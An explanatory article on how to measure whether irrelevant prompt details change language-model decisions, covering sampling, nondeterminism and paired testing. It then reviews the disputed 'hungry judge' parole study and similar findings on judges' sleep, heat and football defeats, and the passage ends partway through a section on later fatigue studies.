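# How to test whether irrelevant details sway AI decisions

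## What does it mean for an irrelevant detail to sway a decision?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and organisations now use the same models to help make decisions about loans, job applicants, patients and legal questions. The prompt then gives the facts of a case and often a rule for deciding it. It usually includes other details too, such as a date, a name or a polite greeting. A detail is irrelevant if, under the stated rule, it should not change the outcome. Researchers often report that irrelevant details change outcomes anyway.

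Such reports matter for fairness, which means treating like cases alike, and for reliability, which means giving the same case the same answer each time. A decision-maker can have one without the other. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) describes a Virginia judge, James Shull, who lost his post for settling a child-custody dispute by tossing a coin. The coin favoured neither parent, but a second toss could have sent the child to the other home. A model that refused every loan application stamped 11:50 would be reliable but unfair to anyone who applied at that minute.

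### From prompt to decision

A model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. If the software draws at random according to those probabilities, it will look up the order in nearly two runs out of three and deny the request in about one run out of fifty. (A run is one answer drawn from a model for one prompt.)

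Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens these probabilities. For a token with score zᵢ and a temperature T, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the customer-service example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the leading token from 63.7% to 86.9%, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 45.3%. The formula has no value at T = 0, so by convention a temperature of zero means that the software always takes the highest-scoring token. That removes the random draw, and one would expect the same prompt to give the same answer every time.

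In practice, the same request often produces different texts even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He traces the differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number processed at once, which varies with demand, changes that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can decide which one the model outputs.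 Software that fixed the order of the additions made all 1,000 texts identical but ran more slowly.

Rounding matters most where a decision is already close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied across several models and types of chip. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built 500 legal questions from US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, and asked three models each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave conflicting answers about which party should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The models date from 2024 and the questions had divided human judges, so the percentages are no guide to routine cases or current models. A legal expert found no unsound analysis in the contradictory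 answers, which gave the same arguments different weight from one run to the next.

Researchers cannot set the temperature to zero on several newer models. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request changes the temperature from its default, and according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, that model ignores any custom value. Many current models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that developers can no longer switch this off. Models generate this reasoning token by token, so an early difference in wording can affect the verdict. Each decision from such a model is one draw from a distribution, so a researcher has to run the prompt many times and count the verdicts to estimate that distribution.

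### Measuring the effect

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, split a prompt into the facts of the case, x, and some accompanying text, n, which the rule makes irrelevant. For each such pair, the model has some probability of returning each possible decision. One of their cases is a mortgage application under a rule that demands a credit score of at least 680. The applicant has 672, so the right answer is a refusal, whether the accompanying text is a harrowing account of housing insecurity or a description of a botanical garden. If the probability of approval differs between the two texts, the text has swayed the decision. For a case x and two details n₀ and n₁, the effect is

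P(decision | x, n₁) − P(decision | x, n₀)

where the upright bar means "given". The text n₀ may also be nothing at all. The prompt without the irrelevant detail is the baseline prompt, and the same case with the detail is the altered prompt. Each probability refers to complete runs, with all the different courses that the reasoning might take averaged together.

An invented example makes the quantities concrete. A model decides 200 parole requests. Each baseline prompt contains a prisoner's record and the rule for granting parole, and the altered prompt adds one sentence: "It is 11:50, just before lunch". The sentence echoes a well-known and disputed finding that human parole boards grant fewer requests as a meal break approaches. A model has no lunch to wait for, so here the sentence can act only as text. Suppose that the true probabilities are these:

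| Number of requests | Chance of parole, baseline prompt | Chance of parole, altered prompt | Effect on each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| 40 | 25% | 30% | +5 points |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

On average, the model grants parole to 84 prisoners with the baseline prompts and 74 with the altered prompts. The parole rate falls from 42% to 37%, and this difference of −5 percentage points is the shift. It measures whether the alteration makes the model harsher overall. But it understates the effect on the 60 prisoners in the top row, who each lose 20 points, and has the wrong sign for the 40 whose chances improve. A different summary ignores the direction of each effect and averages the sizes, which gives (60 × 20 + 40 × 5) / 200 = 7 points.

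The gap between the two summaries can be much wider. If the 40 requests in the middle row had each gained 30 points instead of 5, the gains and losses would have cancelled out. The shift would have been zero, but the average size of the effects would have been 12 points.

Real models show something close to this. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before test questions and compared accuracy with and without them. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off, average accuracy moved by no more than 0.9 points on any of four question sets. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the average change was +0.6 points, but the average size of the change on a question, ignoring direction, was 4.9 points. The researchers had already subtracted the noise floor, which is the apparent change that repeated runs of an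 unchanged prompt produce by chance. In the worst-affected tenth of those questions, accuracy fell by 12.2 points for GPT-5.5 and by 53.2 points for Mistral Large 3.

It also wasn't possible to predict from the questions which answers would change. On a second question set, MMLU-Pro, the correlation between one model's changes and another's averaged 0.00. A model's own uncertainty was a slightly better predictor. Its answers tended to change more on questions where they already varied without the added text, though in no predictable direction. These were test questions with known answers, and adding 10,000 tokens of gibberish is very different from adding one sentence about lunch. But the same arithmetic applies to parole decisions, so an average shift near zero cannot by itself show that a detail doesn't affect individual cases.

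Many studies count flips, which are cases where the decision changes between two prompts. Flips are easy to misread because sampling alone can cause them. In the bottom row of the table, the sentence about lunch has no effect, yet if a researcher ran each prompt once, the two decisions would differ on about 32 of the 100 requests.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, explains the reason more generally. A language model amounts to a family of probability distributions, one for each prompt. To find out what it might have answered to a different prompt, one runs it on that prompt, and its answer to the first prompt has no bearing on the result. Other researchers have proposed a stricter comparison that uses the same underlying random numbers for both prompts, which makes the two answers more likely to be similar. Beckers accepts that this is useful for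 some purposes. But it requires access to the sampling process, which the most popular commercial models do not offer, and it favours stability, which researchers studying swayed decisions may not want. With the simpler method, a single changed answer proves very little, but running both prompts many times on the same case can measure the effect on that case.

### Confounding and randomisation

This measurement is impossible with a human judge, because a judge who has decided a request at 11:50 will remember it and can't decide it afresh after lunch. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, meaning that only one of the two outcomes we want to compare ever happens. A study of human judges therefore has to compare different requests heard at different times, and those requests may differ in more than the hour. For example, if a clerk tends to schedule prisoners with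 long records at the end of the morning, refusals will be more common before lunch even if no judge is ever hungry. The clerk's habit is a confound, which is another difference between the compared conditions that could itself produce the effect.

The usual remedy is randomisation. If a coin toss decides whether each request is heard before or after lunch, the long records will be split roughly equally between the two sessions, as will everything else that might matter, including things nobody thought to write down. Some imbalance will remain by chance, but statistical methods can account for chance, which they can't do for the influence of an unknown clerk. A randomised study of judges still yields only an average effect, because each request is heard only once, at one time of day.

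With a language model, a researcher can test all 200 parole requests both with and without the sentence about lunch, starting a fresh conversation for every run. Because both versions cover the same prisoners with the same records, differences between the requests cannot explain the result. The fresh conversations also rule out the memory and tiredness that could affect a human judge.

Randomisation is still useful, but for a smaller purpose. Companies update their models and server load varies, so running all the baseline prompts on Monday and all the altered prompts on Friday would introduce a new confound. Sending the prompts in random order guards against that.

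Pairing cannot isolate the effect of the added words' meaning. The sentence about lunch also lengthens the prompt, introduces a number and changes which parts of the text are next to each other. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a compound treatment because it combines the factor under study with incidental changes in the text. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference between the two rates is too small to distinguish from chance, so the first result alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender.

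The same doubt applies to the invented example in which the parole rate fell from 42% to 37%. The fall is the effect of adding that sentence in that place, for those 200 requests and that model. To attribute it to the mention of lunch itself, a researcher would need to know what effect another sentence of the same length would have had.

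## Why is the hungry judge finding disputed?

The invented sentence about lunch alludes to a real study of parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a meal break, the figure returned to about 65%. The result became famous as the hungry judge effect. Much of the dispute is about why some prisoners appeared early in a session and others late.

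### The parole hearings

Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges presided over two parole boards, where a criminologist and a social worker advised them. About 78% of the rulings concerned parole, and the rest changes in conditions, such as removing a tracking device or moving to another prison. A late-morning snack and lunch divided each day into three sessions. The judges ruled on about 23 requests a day and spent about six minutes on each.

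The judges rejected 64.2% of the requests, but nearly half of those rejections were postponements, typically of about a month. The researchers counted a postponement as a rejection because it leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged.

Within each session, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero. The lowest points on the graph are also the least certain, because only the longer sessions supplied rulings at the late positions. Some sessions ended after 2 requests, and one ran to 28. Danziger and colleagues therefore left the last 5% of the data from each session out of the graph. They report in their supporting information that the fall would be about 45 percentage points instead of 65 if only 80% of the cases in each session were counted.

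The researchers gave several reasons for thinking that the requests at the end were no weaker than those at the beginning. The judge decided when to stop for food but knew nothing about the next request, because a clerk presented the details only when the prisoner appeared. The order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the proceedings. In a survey, none of 23 lawyers mentioned the order of cases as an influence on rulings. Fifteen of 16 board members thought it made no difference.

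Early and late requests also had similar recorded characteristics. Among the first three cases in a session, 98.1% of prisoners had a rehabilitation programme and the average number of previous prison terms was 1.91. Among the last three, the figures were 98.5% and 1.95. The early cases involved slightly more serious offences, which should have made those rulings harsher.

Danziger and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome. Their model included the judge, the seriousness of the offence, the time served, previous prison terms, any rehabilitation programme, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. An early place in a session still improved a prisoner's odds, though unevenly. Of the nine early positions (three in each session), six had a statistically significant advantage, meaning one larger than chance would readily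 produce. The third position after lunch had a small disadvantage that chance could easily explain.

Another version of the regression tested whether judges turned strict after filling a daily quota of favourable rulings. Instead, judges who had granted more requests earlier in the day were more likely to grant the next one.

The researchers suggested mental depletion as an explanation. According to this theory, making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, and people who have run low on it tend to leave things as they are. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones (7.37 minutes against 5.21) and had longer written verdicts (about 90 words against 47), so refusing a request would be easier for a tired judge.

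Danziger and colleagues offered this explanation cautiously. They had not measured the judges' mood or mental resources, and they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest because the judges ate in every break. When a regression included both the number of rulings and the number of minutes since the break, only the number of rulings predicted refusals. This is some evidence against hunger as the cause, since hunger grows with time, but the two measures are too closely related for the comparison to be decisive.

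### Prisoners without lawyers

Within months, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged the claim about the order of cases in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), a letter to the same journal. They had interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge, and collected 227 further decisions. The interviewees said the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break and start the next prison's afterwards. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last.

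*Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) quotes the letter's figures. Prisoners without a lawyer made up about one-third of the cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. If prisoners with lawyers were mostly heard at the start of each session, the success rate would fall before each break and recover after it, even if the judge never tired.

On these figures, hearing prisoners with lawyers first could lower the success rate by at most 20 percentage points during a session. For example, if six prisoners with lawyers always go before three without, the success rate will be 35% at the first six positions and 15% at the last three. Real sessions vary in length, so the drop will come at different positions on different days, and the average over many days will slope gradually. But that average still cannot start above 35% or end below 15%.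 If half of the prisoners at the end had lawyers, the fall would be only 10 points.

Even perfect sorting would therefore explain less than half of the original decline, whether that decline is taken as 65 points or 45. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard suspected that lawyers with several clients on the same day made the decline steeper by presenting their strongest cases first.

Danziger and colleagues replied in print that the order of cases and the meal break still predicted the rulings after they added legal representation to every regression. The same was true when they left out the postponed cases. They found only 43 instances of a lawyer appearing for more than one prisoner on the same day, fewer than one a day, which is too few to produce the pattern. When they interviewed prison staff again, the staff confirmed that lawyers appeared first come, first served. On grouping by prison, the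 researchers had records for five days, and on all five, prisoners from the same prison appeared both before and after a break.

The reply answers the claim that legal representation explains the whole effect. But it doesn't report whether the effect shrank once the regressions included representation, as the psychologist Glöckner (2016) pointed out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. Five days out of 50 are also weak evidence of how the board grouped the prisons. And a first-come, first-served rule for lawyers doesn't show where prisoners without a lawyer went in the queue.

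### Cases that do not fit before the break

Glöckner raised a different problem, which would exist even if the cases came in random order. He wrote a computer simulation of a judge who never gets tired or hungry and decides every case on its merits.

The program generates 10,000 cases in random order, each with a 36% chance of deserving a favourable ruling, to match the original data. It then gives each case a random length, averaging 7.37 minutes for favourable cases and 5.21 for unfavourable ones, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The judge works through the cases in order and takes a break before any case that would bring the session's total to 60 minutes or more. That case opens the next session. The program then calculates the share of favourable rulings at each position in a session.

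That share started at about 45% and fell towards zero. The judge had treated every case correctly, and the pattern came entirely from the timing of the breaks.

The last few minutes of a session show why. With 15 minutes left, nearly any case will fit. With five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases are short enough, against 46% of unfavourable ones. For 1,000 cases, the numbers work out as follows:

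| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 360 | 640 |
| Share that takes less than five minutes | 12% | 46% |
| Cases that fit | 43 | 294 |

Of the 337 cases that fit in the remaining time, 43 (about 13%) are favourable. The judge usually has less time left at each later position, so the share of favourable rulings keeps falling.

The postponed cases also explain the high share of favourable rulings after a break. The end of the hour is more likely to fall within a long case than a short one, and favourable cases take longer. They are 36% of all cases but take up 44% of the total time (0.36 × 7.37 / (0.36 × 7.37 + 0.64 × 5.21) = 0.44). About 44% of the cases that open a new session should therefore be favourable, which is very close to the simulation's result.

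Glöckner calls this selective dropout, meaning that whether a case goes missing from part of the data depends on its outcome. The same problem can affect a study of language models, for instance if a model's refusals come in a form the researchers cannot score.

The simulated judge has to know roughly how long the next case will take. That seems to conflict with the original account, in which judges knew nothing about it. Glöckner suggested that the thickness of a file or the presence of a lawyer could be enough of a clue, but he conceded that this was a strong assumption. He therefore ran a second version in which the judge can't predict a case's length. If a case runs past the hour, she finishes it and then takes her break.

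In this version the decline disappeared. Whether a session reaches a tenth case depends on the length of the first nine, not on the merits of the tenth, so the share of favourable rulings is 36% at every position.

But a decline came back when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as he took Danziger and colleagues to have done. The last case in a session runs past the hour, so it tends to be long and is favourable more often than the average case. Removing it leaves only cases that ended within the hour, the same selection a judge with foresight would make. The effect is weaker than with foresight because a simulated session has about ten cases, so dropping 5% removes only about one case for every two sessions, and the removed cases do not reappear at the start of the next session. When the simulation also included a slight correlation between successive rulings, the fall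 was about 15 points.

The original researchers may not have cut their data in this way. They said they made the cut because there were few cases at the latest positions, so they may have combined all the days and ended the graph at a fixed position, such as the twelfth. That would have shortened the curve without changing any of the remaining points.

In the original data, among judges who had decided the same number of cases, those who had granted a larger share of requests that day were more likely to take a break. Favourable rulings take longer, so these judges would have been working for longer, which fits a judge who decides when to stop based on the time. Danziger and colleagues also found that the type of case just decided did not affect the chance of a break. But the simulated judge decides when to stop by looking at the next case, so this finding does not test Glöckner's explanation.

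Glöckner estimated that time management could account for a fall of between 15 and 45 points, but it could not explain everything. The real judges started at 65%, well above the simulated 45%. They started high even in the morning, when no cases could have spilled over from an earlier session that day. The real curve was also smoother than the simulated one.

### Is the effect too large?

A separate objection starts from the size of the effect. Psychologists often measure effects by d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that they can compare studies that used different scales. A d of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. To convert a fall from 65% to 5% into d, one first calculates the odds ratio:

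(0.65 / 0.35) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 35

and then multiplies its natural logarithm by √3/π:

d ≈ ln(35) × 0.55 ≈ 1.96

Laboratory studies of mental depletion have found much smaller effects. Glöckner cites a meta-analysis that put the effect size (d) between −0.10 and 0.25 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A joint experiment by 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, found a d of 0.04, which did not differ significantly from zero. Glöckner acknowledges that a morning of parole hearings may well be more exhausting than a short laboratory task, but it would have to be far more exhausting to explain the difference in effect sizes.

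In a 2017 blog post, *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, the psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that the effect was too large to be real. He compared its size to the height difference between young men and women in the Netherlands, which anyone can see without a study. If hunger affected people's minds that strongly, he wrote, society would descend into "minor chaos every day at 11:45", or would have organised itself around the problem long ago. He therefore thought the finding could be dismissed without knowing what had gone wrong.

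The parole board members had not noticed the pattern, which could support Lakens's argument. Danziger and colleagues suggested instead that people in the room might miss it because, on most days, the rate of favorable rulings does not fall all the way to zero.

The size of the fall in favorable rulings is good evidence that mental depletion does not explain all of it. It is little evidence against other explanations, such as the scheduling of cases, because laboratory research on depletion sets no limit on how large their effects can be. Depletion could also have a small effect even if something else causes most of the fall.

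The d of 1.96 also depends heavily on the rate at the end of a session, where there is the least data. With a final rate of 1% instead of 5%, the same formula would give 2.9. With a final rate of 20%, as a fall of 45 points implies, it would give 1.1.

The argument depends on knowing what size of effect would be normal. Researchers have decades of experiments on human tiredness, but much less evidence about language models. In the experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, even meaningless text greatly lowered accuracy on some questions. A large effect from a trivial prompt change is therefore a reason to recheck the experiment, but not enough to dismiss it.

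### New data from the same setting

In August 2025, two of the original researchers and two new colleagues published *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 804 newly collected parole decisions from 2005, 2006 and 2008. They mainly wanted to know whether early release makes prisoners less likely to return to prison. To test this, they needed something arbitrary that affected who got parole, and they used the order of the hearings.

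The decline appeared again but was much smaller. In a footnote, Meier and colleagues describe a fall from 60% to around 30%. In their main text, they describe an advantage of up to 20 points for prisoners who appear early. In a regression with all their controls, each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 points, or about 14 points over ten positions. By the formula above, a fall from 60% to 30% corresponds to a d of 0.69, which is about a third of the original figure but still far above the laboratory results.

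Meier and colleagues suggest that the effect they found may be smaller because they used the full range of positions, without dropping the last 5%. They also excluded 779 postponed cases from their main analysis, whereas the 2011 study counted postponements as rejections. Excluding these cases could have caused selective dropout, because postponements became more common later in a session. When the researchers counted them as rejections, the estimates stayed within the margin of error of the main results.

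Meier and colleagues confirmed part of the 2011 criticism. Prisoners among the first three cases in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later prisoners, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole than comparable prisoners without one. But together these differences would raise the parole rate for the first three cases by only about 3 points (0.17 × 18) relative to later ones.

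The researchers also weighted the cases so that early and late prisoners were almost equally likely to have a lawyer, and the main results held. When they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, the chance of parole fell with position in both groups. Hearing prisoners with lawyers first may have contributed to the decline, but it cannot be the main cause in these data.

Officials told the researchers that the Israel Prison Service had set the order of cases randomly. But people interviewed by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard said that cases were grouped by prison and that prisoners without lawyers went last. A random order is also hard to reconcile with the 2011 study, in which the order depended on when the lawyers arrived.

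The new data do not fully support the officials' statement. A random order would have spread the lawyers evenly through each session, apart from chance differences. The 17-point gap is more than four times its standard error, the typical size of such differences, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. However, 11 of the 12 characteristics that the researchers checked, including the number of prison terms and behaviour in prison, showed no clear relationship with position, so the order does not seem to have sorted prisoners strongly by anything else on record.

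**Time management.** Meier and colleagues also tested several predictions of Glöckner's account, including that cases should be longer at the start of a session than at the end if judges put off long cases until after a break. They found no such trend. Each later position in a session changed the length of a case by an estimated 0.04 minutes, with a standard error of 0.16. But this estimate is too imprecise to rule out the predicted trend. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, includes a decline of 2.7 minutes over ten positions, which is more than the 2.16-minute difference between favourable and unfavourable rulings in the 2011 data.

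Other tests are more informative. The decline hardly changed when the researchers removed the last five minutes of every session, where Glöckner's time-management effect should be strongest. It shrank but remained substantial when they left out the first three or the last three cases. Accounting for the length of the previous case made no difference. Time management may therefore have contributed to the decline, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

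An unrecorded difference between early and late prisoners could still explain the decline. The files did not show, for example, whether a prisoner had other charges pending. Meier and colleagues estimate that such differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole decline. This estimate assumes that the recorded characteristics are a good guide to the unrecorded ones, which nobody can verify from the same files.

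The decline is now reasonably well established, since it appeared in two sets of rulings, but the fall to nearly zero is not. Neither of the specific objections explains the whole pattern, and the cause remains unsettled. Meier and colleagues list tiredness, mood and hunger as possible causes without choosing between them. They also report that Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta re-examined the 2011 data in 2017 and found the same main patterns, but concluded that a preference for the status quo could not fully explain them.

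Independent researchers would find it hard to study the question further with the existing records, because Meier and colleagues had to promise the courts not to share their data, and Glöckner could not obtain the 2011 data. A new study could settle much of the dispute if the board heard cases in random order and fixed its break times in advance.

### The finding as an argument for AI

Chatziathanasiou traces how the hungry judge effect became a standard argument for using AI in law. Critics of software such as COMPAS, which gives judges a risk assessment of a defendant, worry that it may disadvantage certain groups. Defenders often reply that human judges are biased too, and cite the parole study. He found this reply in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for instance, argued in 2017 that the debate about biased algorithms overlooked human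 biases, and mentioned judges who are harsher just before lunch.

Chatziathanasiou objects that this exaggerates the problem AI is supposed to solve. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the 2011 study, he argues, it would have taken on new risks without fixing an existing problem. He also worries about public trust in the courts, and notes that far-right populists in Germany have used the finding to demand less funding for judges and harsher sentences for criminals.

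He concludes from the criticisms that there is no hungry judge effect. That was too strong even in 2022, because weak evidence for an effect does not show that the effect is absent, and the 2025 data make his conclusion harder to defend. His warning about policy still holds, because the right remedy depends on the cause. Meier and colleagues mention compulsory breaks for judges, which would help if judges become harsher as they tire, but would not help a prisoner whose real disadvantage is having no lawyer. If judges merely put off long cases until after lunch, the late refusals are not unfair and need no remedy.

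None of these explanations would show that an algorithm decides better. Only a test of the algorithm itself could do that.

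## What do other disputed findings about judges teach?

Researchers have also linked harsher rulings to lost sleep, hot weather and football defeats. Most of these studies used far more decisions than the original parole study. Critics reran two of them with changes, which shows what the results depended on.

### Lost sleep

In 2017, Kyoungmin Cho, Christopher Barnes and Cristiano Guanara published a study of sentences that US federal judges gave between 1992 and 2003. On the Monday after the clocks go forward in spring, when people have slept about 40 minutes less on average, sentences were about 5% longer than on the Mondays before and after. The researchers calculated that chance would produce a difference that large only 0.5% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Switching to Daylight Saving Time May Lead to Harsher Legal Sentences*, they found no such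 difference on the other weekdays after the change, or in autumn, when people gain an hour.

In *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, the legal scholar Spamann (2018) found that the figures Cho and colleagues published came from a different statistical model than the one their article described. The described model, which Spamann considered theoretically better, showed no significant effect. Neither did a model without control variables, as Cho and colleagues had reported in a note.

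The original study also looked only at the length of prison sentences. When Spamann took account of the judges' choice of whether to imprison anyone at all, the estimate became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant. Suppose a judge normally sends ten offenders to prison, five for 2 months and five for 20, an average of 11 months. One Monday the judge decides not to imprison two of the offenders who would normally get 2 months. Selective dropout again distorts the average, which rises to 13.25 months for the remaining eight, although nobody received a longer sentence and two people received a lighter one. In the 2017 working paper version of *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, Spamann reported that a second measure of harshness pointed in the opposite direction from sentence length.

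Spamann then examined sentences from 13 more years, 2004 to 2016, and found no trace of the effect, which leaves little support for the original claim. If anything, sentences on the Mondays after the clock change were slightly shorter on average.

### Outdoor temperature

In *Temperature and decisions* (2019), the economists Heyes and Saberian reported that US immigration judges grant asylum less often on hot days. They used about 207,000 cases from January 2000 to September 2004. For each additional 10°F (5.6°C) outdoors, the chance of asylum fell by about 1.1 percentage points, or 6.55% of the average rate, even though the courts had climate control.

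The result passed many checks, which Roodman (2025) describes in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*. It almost disappeared when the researchers replaced that day's temperature with the temperature from the day before or 100 days before. It held up when they dropped the winter cases, the rainy days or the most lenient judges.

Spamann (2022), in *Comment on “Temperature and Decisions”*, found errors in the data that none of these checks could detect. The study matched the court in Arlington, Virginia, with weather from Arlington, Texas. The researchers meant to average temperatures from 6am to 4pm local time but used Greenwich time, so their winter averages for New York covered 1am to 11am. The study counted requests that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned, which made up 27% of the cases, as refusals by a judge. It also dropped every case from 2001, because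 it controlled for air pollution and had no carbon monoxide readings for that year.

Spamann made the changes in stages, each added to the ones before:

| Analysis | Cases | Change in asylum rate per 10°F (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2000–2004 | 206,924 | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| Weather from the right place and time | 202,963 | −0.67 | 0.27 |
| Only nearby pollution readings, but keeping cases without them | 248,587 | −0.48 | 0.24 |
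| Fresh copies of the official records | 267,222 | −0.48 | 0.29 |
| Only cases that a judge decided | 138,938 | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| Same analysis, 1990–2019 | 695,084 | +0.27 | 0.14 |
| Hearing date instead of completion date, and fiscal instead of calendar years | 606,754 | +0.30 | 0.13 |

The corrections removed about two-thirds of the effect but did not refute it, because the 95% confidence interval for the corrected 2000–2004 estimate still included both the original figure and zero. The extra years were far more informative, because the most cautious interval in the full sample ran from −0.01 to +0.82, which rules out a fall of 1.1 points.

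The change of date in the last row deals with a possible confound. In 40% of the cases that judges decided, the official completion date came after the last hearing. Spamann suggested to Roodman that a judge who dislikes refusing people to their faces may put off those decisions and write them up later, on a day when it is too hot to go out. Refusals would then cluster on hot days even if heat never changed a decision.

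In *Correction to “Temperature and Decisions”*, Heyes and Saberian (2022) accepted several of the corrections but maintained that their main results were "qualitatively unchanged". They also newly excluded all Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the cases, arguing that many had applied under a special provision for people fleeing forced sterilisation or abortion, which had different criteria. Their corrected estimate was −0.37 points (standard error 0.38) with these applicants included and −0.97 points (standard error 0.48) without them.

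Roodman takes this to mean that judges had less discretion in those cases, but finds that the evidence contradicts that claim. One judge granted asylum to none of the Chinese applicants and another to 90%. When Roodman ran Heyes and Saberian's analysis on Chinese applicants alone, warmer days were associated with considerably more grants. If judges had no discretion, there should have been no effect. Excluding Chinese applicants also made almost no difference to Spamann's estimate for 1990–2019.

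Heyes and Saberian had reported a similar effect of heat on parole hearings in California between 2012 and 2015. Their corrected estimate was a fall of 3.57 points per 10°F. Roodman obtained the records for the next four years, applied the same analysis and found a fall of 0.42 points with a standard error of 0.78, which could easily be due to chance.

The original asylum finding has therefore not held up. Whether heat affects court decisions more generally is less settled. Spamann found no effect in about 470,000 federal sentencing decisions, and a study in New South Wales found essentially none, but studies in Texas and India found harsher outcomes on hot days. Roodman notes that nobody has scrutinised those two studies as closely.

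### Football defeats

Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied 9,234 first-time young offenders in Louisiana between 1996 and 2012. They asked whether judges gave longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly, meaning that bookmakers had favoured it by at least four points. Among games with the same forecast, the result is close to random with respect to the courts, and it cannot affect which offenders appear the following week. The objections to the parole study are therefore much weaker here.

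An unexpected defeat lengthened sentences by about 32 days, or 6% of the average sentence of 514 days. It had no measurable effect on whether a young person went into custody or received probation. The results of other prominent college teams made no difference, and neither did the university's own games in the following week. The effect was larger among judges who had studied at the university.

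The weak point is that the team lost unexpectedly only 14 times. The 781 sentences from those weeks are not 781 independent pieces of evidence, because anything else that happened in one of those weeks could have affected many of them. Eren and Mocan report that the result held when they allowed for similarities among sentences from the same week. Even so, the standard error was 13 days, so the data are compatible with anything from about 6 to 58 extra days. Sentences after unexpected victories were an estimated 11 days shorter, with a standard error of 21, so the data are also compatible with victories shortening sentences as much as defeats lengthened them.

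Chen and Loecher (2019), in *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning*, looked for the same effect using professional football and a much larger set of rulings. Immigration judges denied an additional 1.4% of asylum requests on the day after their city's team lost, and federal judges gave prison sentences that were 0.6% longer. As in Louisiana, unexpected defeats had larger effects. In the asylum courts, the losses affected only applicants without a lawyer. These results give some support to a football effect, though a much smaller one than 6%.

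The same paper reports that bad weather affects judges about as much as a defeat, but Spamann found no clear weather effect in a largely overlapping set of asylum cases. The Louisiana finding is plausible but rests on 14 games. Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis of that study, whose authors needed special permission to use the records.

All these effects are small compared with the effect of who the judge is, which has survived scrutiny. The judge's identity is irrelevant under any reasonable rule for granting asylum, yet earlier research described by Chen and Loecher found that grant rates for applicants of the same nationality in the same city could range from 0 to 68%, depending on the judge. Spamann rejects the temperature effect but accepts that judges differ greatly. After adjusting for the recorded features of the cases, Spamann found a gap of more than 20 points between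 a judge at the 25th percentile of leniency and one at the 75th.

### Rulings in a more arbitrary order

Two later studies looked for effects of tiredness where the order of cases was less open to objection. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, collected the traffic cases that courts in Pulaski County, Arkansas, closed in 2019 and 2020. The chief clerk and lawyers for both sides said that neither the number nor the seriousness of the charges affected the order of cases. Sessions started at fixed times, and the court's recording software logged when each hearing began.

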